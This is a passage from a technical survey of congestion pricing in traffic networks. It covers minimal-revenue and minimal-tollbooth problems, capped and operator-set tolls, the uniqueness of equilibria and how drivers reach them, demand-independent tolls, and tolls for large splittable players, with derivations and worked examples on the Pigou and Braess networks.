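Each user pays $\tau_{sw}+\tau_{wt}$. This total can be zero only if the shortcut's toll is at least $0.5$. If the authority cannot toll the shortcut, then $\tau_{wt}$ must be at least $0.5$, so everyone pays at least $0.5$ and the marginal-cost tolls are the cheapest available.

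### The least revenue

Some of the money that marginal-cost tolls collect isn't needed to steer traffic. For example, if demand is fixed and everyone has to cross the same bridge, a toll on the bridge changes nobody's route. *Minimal-revenue congestion pricing part I* (Dial, 1999) gave a fast algorithm for removing such charges when all trips start at one origin. *Minimal-revenue congestion pricing Part II* (Dial, 2000) recast the problem as a linear program, turned its dual into a longest-path problem and extended the method to many origins.

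With one origin, each node $v$ needs only one label $p_v$, the total delay and toll of getting there from the origin. Tolls cannot be negative, so $p_w\ge p_v+c_{vw}$ on every edge that carries traffic. Each label is therefore at least the delay of the longest path to its node along edges in use, and setting every label equal to that delay satisfies all the conditions. The toll on an edge from $v$ to $w$ is then $p_w-p_v-c_{vw}$, or zero if that is negative, which can happen only on an unused edge.

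Each trip's travel time plus tolls now equals the travel time of the slowest route in use to the same destination, and people on that route pay no toll. In the Braess network, the labels of $s$, $v$, $w$ and $t$ are $0$, $0.5$, $1$ and $1.5$, so the formula gives a toll of $1-0.5-0=0.5$ on the shortcut and zero on every other edge.

The method works only if the edges in use form no cycle. The optimum from a single origin meets this condition if delays are positive. Penchina (2004), in *Minimal-revenue congestion pricing*, showed that Dial's first algorithm also works for many origins and one destination, such as a morning commute into a city center. With many origins and many destinations, one toll has to fit several sets of labels, so the authority needs the general method.

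### The fewest tolled edges

Toll booths cost money, so an authority may prefer to toll as few edges as possible. The number of tolled edges is not a linear function of the tolls, and minimizing it is much harder than minimizing revenue. Basu, Lianeas and Nikolova (2015) proved in *New Complexity Results and Algorithms for the Minimum Tollbooth Problem* that the problem is NP-hard even with one commodity and linear latency functions, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. Approximating the smallest number within a factor of $1.1377$ is also NP-hard.

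Basu and colleagues also found an exact polynomial-time algorithm for *series-parallel* networks, which are built from single edges by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. The algorithm tabulates the possible solutions for each piece and combines them. The Braess network is not series-parallel because of its shortcut. The general problem remains NP-hard even if the authority can close roads that the optimum leaves empty.

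### When tolls are a loss to users

So far, the authority has fixed the target and then looked for cheap tolls. If it cannot return the revenue, it may do better with another target. For example, on the two roads with delays $x$ and $0.5+0.5x$, users whose value of time is 1 are worse off under even the cheapest tolls for the optimum than they are without tolls.

Cole and colleagues therefore look for the tolls that minimize the *total cost*, which is latency plus tolls. They prove that marginal-cost tolls never reduce the total cost when latency functions are linear, and the same proof works when every latency function has the form $a_ex^p+b_e$ with the same $p$. They know of networks in which marginal-cost tolls do reduce the total cost, but the latency functions there resemble steps, and Cole and colleagues call the example contrived.

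With linear latency functions, no tolls do better than closing the right roads. Suppose this were false, and take the smallest network in which tolls do better. Every edge in it carries traffic, since deleting an unused edge would give a smaller example. Among the best tolls, choose those with the smallest sum. Lowering one of them slightly must raise the users' cost, since otherwise the lower tolls would be at least as good and have a smaller sum. But with linear latency functions, the equilibrium changes in proportion to small changes in the tolls, so raising the same toll slightly must lower the cost. This contradicts the choice of the best tolls. The Braess toll is an example, because closing the shortcut would have the same effect.

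Tolls can help more when latency functions are nonlinear. In a network with $n$ nodes, they can reduce the users' cost by a factor of up to $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$, and in some networks they reduce it by the same factor relative to the best road closures.

Finding the best tolls is hard even when delays are linear. With no tolls, the cost is at most $4/3$ of the minimum, by the bound on the price of anarchy, and Cole and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP. They build a network like Braess's with an arbitrary road network of zero-delay edges in the middle. If that middle part contains two routes that never meet, each joining a given pair of nodes, tolls can keep two streams of traffic apart and bring everyone's cost to $1.5$. Otherwise, the cost is at least 2 whatever the tolls. An algorithm with a guarantee below $4/3$ could therefore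 decide whether two such routes exist, which is NP-hard.

Those results concern fixed tolls set with full knowledge of demand. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga, in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, consider charges that depend on an edge's load and that the authority must announce before it knows the demand. For each demand, they compare the users' cost, including charges, with the optimal total latency, and they take the worst case over all demands.

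On parallel links, charges that vary continuously with load leave no user better off. Whatever the charges, some link in use carries at least as much traffic as it would without them, so its users face at least the old delay. Because the charges are continuous, all users bear the same total cost of delay plus charge, so users of the other links are no better off either.

A charge that jumps at a certain load can help. In the Pigou network, suppose the fast road is free up to a load of $0.5$ and prohibitively expensive beyond it. The first $0.5$ of demand takes the fast road and the rest takes the slow one, which is optimal at every level of demand. Nobody pays, so the ratio is 1. People on the slow road would like to switch, but one more user on the fast road would trigger the charge.

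For two parallel links with any linear latency functions, a rule of this kind reduces the worst ratio from $4/3$ to $5/4$. But a hard limit wastes capacity when demand is so high that both links should carry more. A better rule uses a finite charge that applies only over a range of loads and disappears above it. The best possible ratio for two links lies between $1.191$ and $1.192$. For more than two parallel links, Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga show only that the ratio can be below $4/3$, and they leave open the question of other networks. An authority could enforce such a rule without charging money, by limiting how many vehicles may enter or by lowering the speed limit once traffic passes the threshold.

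### Edges with no toll or a capped toll

London and Stockholm charge only for access to the center, and Bergen charges at a ring around it. When the authority can toll only some edges, or must keep each toll under a cap, it can still use the linear program to check whether a given target is possible. If the optimum is not possible, the authority wants the best load that the permitted tolls can implement. Finding that load is a different kind of problem because the constraints involve the equilibrium.

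Tolls can reduce total latency even under a small cap. If the toll on the fast road of the Pigou network is at most $0.2$, the best achievable load there is $0.8$. Total latency is then $0.84$, compared with $0.75$ at the optimum and 1 without tolls. *Reconciling Selfish Routing with Social Good* (2017) studies tolls that are each at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the edge's delay. Under this cap, no user's trip takes more than $1+\epsilon$ times as long as the fastest alternative, because otherwise the tolls would be too small to keep the user from switching. In the Pigou example, the toll of $0.2$ is a quarter of the fast road's delay of $0.8$, and the slow road takes $1.25$ times as long. Small tolls therefore limit unfairness, and for the same reason they limit how far the authority can move traffic.

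For parallel roads, *Computing Optimal Tolls with Arc Restrictions and Heterogeneous Players* (Jelinek, Klaas and Schäfer, 2014) gives a rule that finds the smallest possible toll on every road at once, even when users value time differently. With the roads sorted by their delay at the target, each gap between neighboring roads adds to the toll of every road on its faster side. The amount added is the difference in delay times the highest value of time among users on the slower side. In the earlier example with roads A, B and C, the delays were $0.5$, $0.75$ and $1$, and users valued time at 3 or 1. Only low-value users are on C, so the gap between B and C adds $0.25\cdot1=0.25$ to both A and B. Some high-value users are on B, so the gap between A and B adds $0.25\cdot3=0.75$ to A. The tolls are $1$, $0.25$ and $0$, as before. Since no valid toll on A is lower, any cap below 1 on A rules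 out this target.

Now suppose B cannot have a toll. Anyone on C would switch to B if B took less than 1, so C can be in use only if B carries at least half the traffic. The best load puts $0.2$ on A, $0.5$ on B and $0.3$ on C, for a total latency of $0.9$, compared with 1 without tolls and $0.8375$ with tolls on every road. If everyone's value of time is 1, a toll of $0.5$ on A implements this load. With the mixed population, the toll has to be $0.5\cdot3=1.5$, but the load is the same. Jelinek and colleagues prove that on parallel roads with some untollable edges, differences in the value of time never change the best achievable total latency. For linear latency functions, they use this result to solve the mixed case with an algorithm for identical users.

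For more general latency functions on parallel roads, Harks and colleagues search over the amount of traffic on the untolled roads. That traffic settles into an equilibrium with a common delay $L$. They divide the remaining traffic among the tolled roads to minimize its total latency, subject to no tolled road taking longer than $L$. The toll on each tolled road that carries traffic equals $L$ minus the road's delay. Total latency can have several local minima as the amount of untolled traffic varies, so the search must cover the whole range. For common families of latency functions, including those from queueing theory, the range splits into a few pieces on which total latency is convex, which makes the search fast.

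On networks more general than parallel roads, the best tolls probably can't be computed efficiently. Harks and colleagues cite a proof by Hoefer, Olbrich and Skopalik that finding the best tolls on a given subset of edges is NP-hard with two commodities and linear latency functions. Jelinek and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even with one commodity when tolls are capped and users value time differently. If the authority may also choose which edges to toll, up to a given number, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total latency within any constant factor of the best, unless P = NP.

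These are worst cases, and the heuristics of Harks and colleagues do much better on real road networks. The heuristics begin with marginal-cost tolls on the permitted edges and compute the resulting equilibrium. They then raise the toll wherever an edge carries more than its optimal load, lower it wherever the edge carries less, and repeat with shrinking steps. To choose the edges, Harks and colleagues ranked those with too much traffic by marginal-cost toll. The table shows how far total travel time remained above the minimum with their best-performing heuristic:

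| Network | Edges | No tolls | 5 tolled | 25 tolled | 50 tolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin–Friedrichshain | 523 | 9.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Berlin–Mitte | 2,935 | 6.7% | 6.4% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Switzerland | 6,334 | 5.4% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Berlin–Prenzlauer Berg | 749 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Sioux Falls | 76 | 2.5% | 1.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Anaheim | 914 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

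With 25 tolled edges, the excess fell by at least 35% on all eight networks tested, and by more than 70% on all but the Swiss network and Berlin–Mitte. The choice of edges matters a great deal. In Friedrichshain, 25 edges chosen at random left an average excess of $8.5\%$, and the best of 50 random choices left $5.1\%$. Ranking edges by how much their traffic exceeded the optimum, without regard to marginal cost, left $6.8\%$. The ranking by marginal-cost toll is less reliable when very few edges are tolled. In Sioux Falls, tolls on the two top-ranked edges left the excess at $2.5\%$, while the best random pair reduced it to $2.0\%$.

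### Caps on private operators

Sometimes road operators set the tolls instead of the authority. In Santiago de Chile, 12 operators run urban highways and choose their own tolls, up to a cap specific to each highway. *Network Pricing* (Correa, Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) models each operator as a player who owns one edge and maximizes its toll times its load. Without regulation, competition between operators may have no equilibrium or several, and total latency can be arbitrarily worse than with no tolls. If demand were fixed, an operator whose edge everyone must use could charge any amount.

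Correa and colleagues prove that the authority can solve these problems by capping each operator's toll at the marginal-cost toll for the optimum. In the only equilibrium among the operators, each charges its cap, so the users' equilibrium is the optimum. No group of operators can profit by deviating together. The result holds for convex latency functions that make the users' equilibrium unique, and it covers elastic demand.

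The proof depends on how much traffic an operator loses by raising its toll. Suppose the toll on an edge with load $x$ rises by a small $\delta$. The load falls by at most about $\delta/\ell_e'(x)$, because with a larger drop the edge would have lost users even though its toll plus delay had fallen. The operator gains $\delta x$ from the users who stay and loses at most $\tau_e\delta/\ell_e'(x)$ from those who leave. Raising the toll is therefore profitable whenever $\tau_e<x\,\ell_e'(x)$.

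Suppose that in some equilibrium a few operators charged less than their caps. Each of them must charge at least $x\,\ell_e'(x)$, so $x\,\ell_e'(x)$ is less than the cap $f^*_e\,\ell_e'(f^*_e)$, and each of their edges must carry less than its optimal load. But lowering some tolls and leaving the rest unchanged cannot reduce traffic on every edge whose toll fell, so no such equilibrium exists.

The same argument applies to lower caps, as long as they implement the optimum and none exceeds the marginal-cost toll. It does not cover the solution to the Braess network in which nobody pays a toll. If the authority capped the shortcut's toll at $0.5$ and all others at zero, the shortcut's owner would earn nothing by charging the full $0.5$. At a lower toll $m$, a share $1-2m$ of the traffic uses the shortcut, so the owner maximizes $m(1-2m)$ by charging $0.25$. Half the traffic then takes the shortcut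 and everyone's cost is $1.75$. Marginal-cost caps restore the optimum, but each user's cost is 2. When there is a single commodity and latency functions are polynomials of degree at most $d$ with nonnegative coefficients, users under the best caps that meet the two conditions above bear at most $d+1$ times the cost under the least-revenue tolls.

The caps also have to differ from edge to edge, because a single cap for all operators cannot always achieve the optimum, according to Correa and colleagues. *Toll Caps in Privatized Road Networks* (2018) studies such a single cap.

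An operator who owns several edges may want to charge less than the caps. In one example, an operator owns two consecutive edges of a route, with caps of $1/6$ and $1/3$. Lowering the first toll to $1/8$ draws more traffic onto the route, and the second edge gains more revenue than the first loses, so profit rises from $0.1389$ to $0.1400$. The caps still work if raising the toll on one edge never drives traffic away from the operator's other edges. This is always true on parallel roads, since traffic that leaves one road can only move to another or stay at home.

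## Checking that the target is the only equilibrium and that users reach it

The duality theorem gives tolls under which the target is an equilibrium. If the same tolls allow other equilibria, users may settle at a load that the authority did not choose. But all equilibria have the same load when each user is a negligible part of the traffic, tolls are fixed and every latency function strictly increases. This holds even if users value time differently.

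### Why the load is unique

Let $f$ and $g$ be two equilibria under the same fixed tolls $\tau$. Write $f^i_e$ for the traffic of class $i$ on edge $e$ and $\theta_i>0$ for the class's value of time. Dividing a class's costs by $\theta_i$ converts them into time and leaves its cheapest paths the same, so edge $e$ costs the class $\ell_e(f_e)+\tau_e/\theta_i$. In $f$, everyone is on a cheapest path. Rerouting the class as in $g$, with delays frozen at their values in $f$, therefore cannot lower its total cost:

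$$\sum_e\Bigl(\ell_e(f_e)+\frac{\tau_e}{\theta_i}\Bigr)(g^i_e-f^i_e)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The same holds with $f$ and $g$ exchanged. When the two inequalities are added, the tolls cancel, because each toll appears once with $g^i_e-f^i_e$ and once with $f^i_e-g^i_e$. Summing over the classes then leaves only total loads:

$$\sum_e\bigl(\ell_e(f_e)-\ell_e(g_e)\bigr)(g_e-f_e)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

On an edge where $g_e>f_e$, the first factor is negative and the second is positive, and the signs are reversed where $g_e<f_e$. Any edge with different loads would thus make the sum negative, so the loads are equal on every edge.

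The tolls cancel within each class separately, so they may differ between classes. Maheshwari and colleagues state the result for class-specific tolls and include fuel costs. The assumption that users are negligible matters, because Bhaskar and colleagues note that players with larger amounts of divisible traffic can have several equilibria. *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls* (Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch, 2025) also shows that equilibria under tolls can differ in users' costs in a model where queues build up and dissolve over time.

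A unique load on each edge does not determine which users are on it. Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, considers two classes of users and two identical roads whose delay equals their load. Without tolls, every equilibrium puts half the traffic on each road, but the classes can be split between the roads in any way that keeps the loads equal. Different combinations of paths can also produce the same loads, for example when drivers choose between two roads to a junction and again between two roads beyond it. Each user's delay plus tolls is the same in all these equilibria, but emissions on a street may differ if one class drives older cars.

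### Edges with constant delay

The last inequality still restricts the equilibria when some latency functions are constant over an interval. None of its terms can be positive, so all must be zero, and two equilibrium loads can differ only on edges whose delay is the same at both loads. Because demand is fixed, both loads also have the same net traffic into each node. The shift from one load to the other must therefore go around a loop of constant-delay edges, possibly following some edges backwards. If the network has no such loop, the equilibrium load is unique.

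The Braess network passes this test. Its three constant-delay edges form a chain from $s$ through $w$ and $v$ to $t$, with no loop, so any tolls that implement a target there implement it uniquely.

Two parallel roads that each have latency 1 at any load fail the test. Suppose the authority wants half a unit of traffic on each, perhaps to share the noise between two neighborhoods. Equal fixed tolls allow every split, and unequal ones send everyone to the road with the lower toll, so no fixed tolls make the target the only equilibrium. Marginal-cost tolls don't help either, because they are zero when latency is constant.

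A toll equal to the load solves the problem. A road with load $x$ then costs $1+x$, and the costs are equal only at an even split. When users value time alike, the same repair works in any network. Take fixed tolls that implement the target $u$ and replace each with

$$\tau_e+\varepsilon\,(x-u_e)$$

for some small $\varepsilon>0$. Nothing changes at the target, but the cost of every edge now strictly increases with load, so the target is the only equilibrium. If some $\tau_e$ is zero, this toll would be negative at low loads. The authority can avoid that by first moving along the half-ray to tolls that are all positive, which is possible when all delays at the target are positive.

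### Varying tolls and different values of time

The uniqueness proof can break down when tolls vary with load and users value time differently. The tolls in the two inequalities then differ, so they no longer cancel. Each edge is left with the extra term

$$\bigl(\tau_e(f_e)-\tau_e(g_e)\bigr)\sum_i\frac{g^i_e-f^i_e}{\theta_i}.$$

If all users have the same $\theta$, the sum has the same sign as $g_e-f_e$, and a toll that rises with load makes the term zero or negative. With several classes, the term can be positive. For example, if an edge gains $0.3$ units of users with value of time 3 and loses $0.2$ units with value of time 1 between $f$ and $g$, its load rises by $0.1$ and its toll rises, but the sum is $0.3/3-0.2/1=-0.1$, so the term is positive. Measuring costs in money removes this problem from the toll terms but creates it in the delay terms, unless the delays are constant.

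The load may be unique even though this proof fails. On two parallel roads, for example, tolls that strictly increase with load always give a unique load. Extra traffic on one road makes that road less attractive to every user, whatever their value of time, so two different splits cannot both be equilibria.

### How users get to the equilibrium

Drivers will not all find their equilibrium routes on the first day of a new toll, so Sandholm requires more than a unique equilibrium. Under *evolutionary implementation*, traffic must reach the target from every starting point and under every reasonable way drivers might adjust their routes.

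An adjustment process counts as reasonable if it meets three main requirements. Traffic must respond smoothly to current conditions, it must keep moving as long as someone could gain by switching, and paths with lower costs must tend to gain users. The third requirement means that if $V_P$ is the rate at which path $P$ gains traffic and $C_P$ is its cost, then $\sum_P V_PC_P$ is negative whenever traffic is moving. This sum is the rate at which the Beckmann potential changes, so the potential falls until traffic reaches an equilibrium. If latency functions strictly increase, traffic can stop at only one load.

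Fixed tolls therefore bring users to the target from any starting point, including after a disturbance. This holds even if users value time differently, provided each class moves toward routes that are lower-cost for it. The theorem does not cover the case where all drivers choose their routes each day based on the previous day's costs, since they can overshoot the equilibrium every day.

If the authority knows neither how many people want to travel nor how much they value each trip, Sandholm proposes a marginal-cost toll that varies with load, $x\,\ell_e'(x)$. This toll makes total latency the potential, so selfish drivers reduce total latency until they reach the optimum, provided marginal cost rises with load on every edge. Once traffic has settled, the authority can fix the tolls at their current values.

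Marginal-cost tolls are one member of a family of prices with the same effect. For any number $\eta>-1$, Sandholm sets

$$p_e(x)=\frac{x\,\ell_e'(x)-\eta\,\ell_e(x)}{1+\eta}.$$

Delay plus price is then the edge's marginal cost divided by $1+\eta$. This factor is the same on every edge, so it does not affect which routes have the lowest total. In the Pigou network with $\eta=1/3$, drivers on the fast road pay $0.25$ at the optimum and drivers on the slow road receive $0.25$. The authority breaks even, and every driver's delay plus price is $0.75$, compared with 1 without tolls.

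Lower values of $\eta$ magnify the cost differences between routes. Sandholm suggests that this could speed up adjustment but would require higher tolls. When people can stay at home, each value of $\eta$ maximizes a different measure of welfare, equal to the benefits of travel minus $1/(1+\eta)$ times total delay. An authority worried about pollution could choose a negative $\eta$ to give delay more weight.

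### When current externalities mislead

Sandholm's drivers attach different values to making a trip but have the same value of time. Fujishima shows what can happen without that assumption. Half a unit of users with value of time $0.5$ and half a unit with value $1.5$ share the two identical roads. The authority wants to minimize the money value of travel time. It charges each road's users the current money value of the delay that one more driver imposes on the others, which depends on the mix of users as well as the load. Three different loads are equilibria:

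| Low-value users on road 1 | High-value users on road 1 | Load on road 1 | Toll on road 1 | Toll on road 2 | Money value of travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.479 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.479 |

The outer two equilibria are mirror images, and both are optimal. Most small disturbances push traffic away from the middle one, but from some starting points traffic moves toward it, so the authority cannot be sure of reaching an optimum.

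Fixing the tolls at $0.375$ and $0.625$ removes the problem, because the uniqueness proof then applies and the last row is the only equilibrium. Fujishima proposes a varying toll that the authority can compute from traffic counts alone. The authority assumes that each road always has the same mix of users as at the chosen optimum. In the example, this gives a toll of about $0.64x$ on road 1 and $1.5x$ on road 2. Fujishima proves that for two classes on two such roads, traffic reaches the optimum under *replicator dynamics*, in which people copy others who are doing better than average. The proof does not extend to larger networks.

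With varying tolls, traffic can also settle short of the optimum when total latency is not convex, as on the two identical roads where the delay jumps at a load of $0.1$. *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) shows that occasional mistakes can help. The model has a finite number of players, and each choice carries a price equal to the harm it currently does to the other players. In every period, one randomly picked player reconsiders and chooses option $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\pi_a/\varepsilon}$, where $\pi_a$ is the payoff from $a$ minus its price. Mistakes are rare when $\varepsilon$ is small.

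In the long run, the share of time that players spend in an arrangement is proportional to $e^{U/\varepsilon}$, where $U$ is their total payoff before prices. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, they spend about 150 times as long in an arrangement as in one whose total payoff is lower by 1. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, they spend nearly all their time at the overall optimum. But Sandholm acknowledges that the time needed to leave a worse equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, so a large city may never reach this long-run behavior.

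### Steering people as they learn

Recent work designs payments around the learning process, for example by charging for growth in congestion. In *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (2026), drivers pay extra on a route in proportion to how fast its delay is growing, and receive a bonus on a route whose delay is falling. This discourages them from rushing to a route that others are also joining. In an example with three routes, costs become equal almost immediately, and drivers then change routes gradually. The charge disappears once traffic is steady, so it makes the approach to an equilibrium smoother without changing the equilibrium.

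*Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) uses a toll to move the equilibrium. In a network similar to Braess's, half the traffic takes the middle route without tolls, and a quarter takes each outer route. The authority tolls the middle route and changes the toll $\tau$ at the rate $x-\tau/100$, where $x$ is the traffic on that route. The toll stops changing only when $\tau=100x$, so even a little traffic keeps the toll high. In simulations with three learning rules and three starting points, traffic moved to the outer routes, about half on each. The authority did not need to know exactly how drivers weigh money against time.

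Computer scientists study a related problem with a small number of players and weaker assumptions about how they learn. A player has *no regret* if any shortfall between their average payoff per round and that of the best single strategy in hindsight shrinks to zero over time. Such players may settle into behavior that a mediator does not want. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) asks whether the mediator can lead them to a chosen equilibrium with payments whose average per round shrinks to zero. The total cannot stay bounded, because players could ignore a bounded total and still have no regret, since its average per round also shrinks to zero.

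*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) shows that a mediator can steer players to a target equilibrium without knowing their payoffs in advance. The target is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the mediator sends each player a private recommendation and nobody gains by ignoring it. The mediator first pays players in ways that reveal their preferences, then computes the correlated equilibrium it prefers, and finally pays players to follow its recommendations. After $T$ rounds, the distance from the target is at most of order $T^{-1/4}$ and average payments are at most of order $T^{-1/8}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound on payments therefore takes about 256 times as many rounds. The guarantee assumes that players learn separately in each situation that the mediator labels as different. The paper tests the method on a small coordination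 game and a simplified form of poker, not on traffic.

Payments can vanish in these games because the target is already an equilibrium without them. In the Pigou network, the toll must remain because the optimum is not an equilibrium without it. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) proves that no scheme with vanishing payments works for all games in which the mediator also steers players by choosing what to tell them about an uncertain state of the world.

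### Tolls that are right at every demand

Fixed tolls can miss the optimum when demand changes, although the toll of $0.5$ in the Pigou network does not. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues determine which latency functions guarantee that such *demand-independent optimal tolls* exist. The answer is functions of the form

$$\ell_e(x)=t_e+a_ex^\beta,$$

with the same exponent $\beta$ on every edge. Linear functions have this form, and so do the Bureau of Public Roads functions if planners use the same power on all roads.

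The marginal cost of such an edge is

$$t_e+(\beta+1)a_ex^\beta=(\beta+1)\Bigl(\ell_e(x)-\frac{\beta}{\beta+1}\,t_e\Bigr).$$

Suppose the authority pays users $\frac{\beta}{\beta+1}t_e$ for taking edge $e$. At every load, the edge's full cost is then its marginal cost divided by $\beta+1$. Users therefore choose the paths with the lowest marginal cost, so the equilibrium is optimal for any demand. These payments are Sandholm's prices with $\eta=\beta$, the only value for which the prices do not vary with load. They do not depend on $a_e$ either, so they remain optimal if rain reduces a road's capacity but leaves the travel time on the empty road unchanged.

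The payments can usually be turned into tolls. In a network without directed cycles, number the nodes so that every edge leads to a higher number, and add to each edge a charge proportional to the increase. All paths between the same two nodes receive the same total charge, so nobody changes route, and a large enough charge makes every toll nonnegative. In the Braess network, a simpler solution is a toll of $0.5$ on the shortcut alone. At demands between $0.5$ and 1, the optimum keeps a load of $0.5$ on both congestible edges and sends just enough traffic over the shortcut to do so. The toll has the same effect. (Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give a toll of 1 for this edge, but that would keep everyone off the shortcut at every demand, and their own theorem gives $0.5$.)

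Directed cycles can make negative tolls unavoidable. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give an example with an origin $O$, a destination $D$ and junctions $A$ and $B$. The roads $O\to B$ and $A\to D$ have delay $4x$. The roads $O\to A$, $A\to B$ and $B\to D$ take 2, and $B\to A$ takes 1. The optimum uses the connector $B\to A$ when demand is below $1/4$ and the connector $A\to B$ when it is above 1. It never uses both at once, but the same tolls must suit both situations. For the tolls to be optimal at every demand, toll plus half the empty-road delay must add up to the same number on all four routes:

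| Route | Half the empty-road delay |
|---|---|
| $O\to B\to A\to D$ | 0.5 |
| $O\to A\to B\to D$ | 3 |
| $O\to A\to D$ | 1 |
| $O\to B\to D$ | 1 |

Together, the two routes that use connectors contain the same edges as the two direct routes, plus the connectors. The connectors' tolls must therefore add up to $2-3.5=-1.5$, so at least one is negative. With a single origin and destination, the authority can cover the subsidies by adding the same charge to every trip. This also works for several commodities if the nodes can be ordered so that every trip's destination comes after its origin.

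No other form guarantees such tolls among smooth, strictly increasing latency functions with strictly convex total latency. For any other function $\ell$ in this class, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues construct two parallel roads, with delays $\ell(x)$ and $\ell(x)+t$ for some constant $t$, on which no fixed tolls are optimal at every demand. Using different exponents on different roads causes the same problem. Suppose one road has delay $x$ and the other has delay $1+y^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are their loads. When both carry traffic, the optimum satisfies $2x=1+3y^2$, and the first road's toll must exceed the second's by $(1-y^2)/2$. This difference falls from $0.5$ at a demand of $0.5$ to $0.375$ at $1.375$ and zero at 3.

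The theorem also assumes that all users value time equally. In the Pigou network with 70% of users at value of time 1 and 30% at value 3, a toll of $0.5$ implements the optimum when demand is 1. If demand doubles with the same mix, there are $0.6$ units of high-value users, and all of them take the fast road at that toll. The authority must raise the toll to $1.5$ to bring the road's load back to $0.5$. In this case, leaving the toll unchanged increases total latency only slightly, to $1.76$ instead of $1.75$.

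## Tolls for large players and indivisible loads

A delivery company that sends hundreds of vans over the same road slows its own vans as well as everyone else's. The tolls described so far are designed for users who are each negligible, so they charge for the whole delay that a vehicle causes. A large player already considers the delay to its own vehicles when choosing routes, so the usual toll makes it count that delay twice. A large player is *splittable* if it can divide its traffic among several paths, as the company can, and *unsplittable* if all its traffic must take the same path.

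### Splittable players in the Pigou network

Suppose $n$ players each control $1/n$ of the traffic in the Pigou network, and the fast road has a toll of $\tau$. If player $i$ puts $y_i$ on the fast road and the total load there is $x$, the player's cost is $y_i(x+\tau)+(1/n-y_i)$. Moving slightly more traffic onto the fast road changes this cost at the rate

$$x+\tau+y_i-1 .$$

The term $y_i$ is the delay that the extra traffic causes to the player's own vehicles on that road. At equilibrium the rate is zero for everyone, so all players have the same $y_i=x/n$, and therefore $x(1+1/n)=1-\tau$. Setting $x=1/2$ gives the toll that implements the optimum:

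$$\tau=\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\tfrac1n\Bigr).$$

| Players | Load with no toll | Toll for the optimum | Load with a toll of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| Very many | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A single player minimizes total latency without any toll. With two players, the nonatomic toll of $0.5$ is too high and leaves a load of only $1/3$ on the fast road. Total latency is then $7/9$, the same as with no toll.

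### Swamy's theorem

In a general network, the cost to player $i$ of sending slightly more traffic over edge $e$ is

$$\theta_i\bigl(\ell_e(f_e)+f^i_e\,\ell_e'(f_e)\bigr)+\tau_e ,$$

where $f^i_e$ is the player's own traffic on the edge and $\theta_i$ is the player's value of time. Fixing the target load $u$ fixes the delay and its slope. It does not fix $f^i_e$, so the authority also has to work out how the players will share each edge.

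Swamy, in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*, finds the shares and the tolls together by solving a convex program:

$$\min\ \sum_i\theta_i\sum_e\Bigl(\ell_e(u_e)\,f^i_e+\tfrac12\,\ell_e'(u_e)\,(f^i_e)^2\Bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i f^i_e\le u_e\ \text{ for every edge } e,$$

where each $f^i$ must carry player $i$'s traffic from its origin to its destination. Without the squared term, this would be the class-weighted linear program for negligible users. The objective isn't anybody's actual cost. Swamy chose it because its derivative with respect to $f^i_e$ is $\theta_i(\ell_e(u_e)+f^i_e\ell_e'(u_e))$, the player's cost of extra traffic at the target load, before tolls. The multipliers of the limits $u_e$ are the tolls. At an optimal solution, each player uses only paths on which extra traffic costs that player least, tolls included.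 If $x\,\ell_e(x)$ is convex on every edge, this is enough for an equilibrium.

Swamy proved that tolls implement a feasible load $u$ if and only if the program has an optimal solution that reaches the limit on every edge. Every minimal load meets this condition, because any feasible flow within the limits must reach them on every edge. The optimal load is minimal when delays are positive, and otherwise the authority can replace it with a minimal load that has the same total latency. Optimal tolls therefore always exist for splittable players, even when they have different origins, destinations and values of time.

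For example, let two players each control half the traffic in the Pigou network, with values of time 1 and 3. For the target of $0.5$ on the fast road, the program puts $0.125$ units of the first player's traffic and $0.375$ of the second's there, and sets a toll of $0.375$. Extra traffic on the fast road then costs the first player $0.5+0.125+0.375=1$ per unit and the second $3(0.5+0.375)+0.375=3$, the same as on the slow road.

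Splittable players can also sustain some loads that negligible users cannot. Return to the junctions $A$ and $B$ with a connector in each direction, and suppose that one player has a unit of traffic arriving at $A$ and another has a unit arriving at $B$, all bound for $D$. The roads from $A$ and $B$ to $D$ have delay $x$, and each connector takes $0.5$. Without tolls, the players are in equilibrium when each sends $0.75$ straight to $D$ and $0.25$ across a connector. A small amount of extra traffic then adds to the player's total delay at the same rate on either route, $1+0.75$ on the direct road and $0.5+1+0.25$ through the other junction. The load is not minimal, because the two streams on the connectors bring no collective benefit. Each player still gains by spreading out its traffic, because its vehicles then slow one another less.

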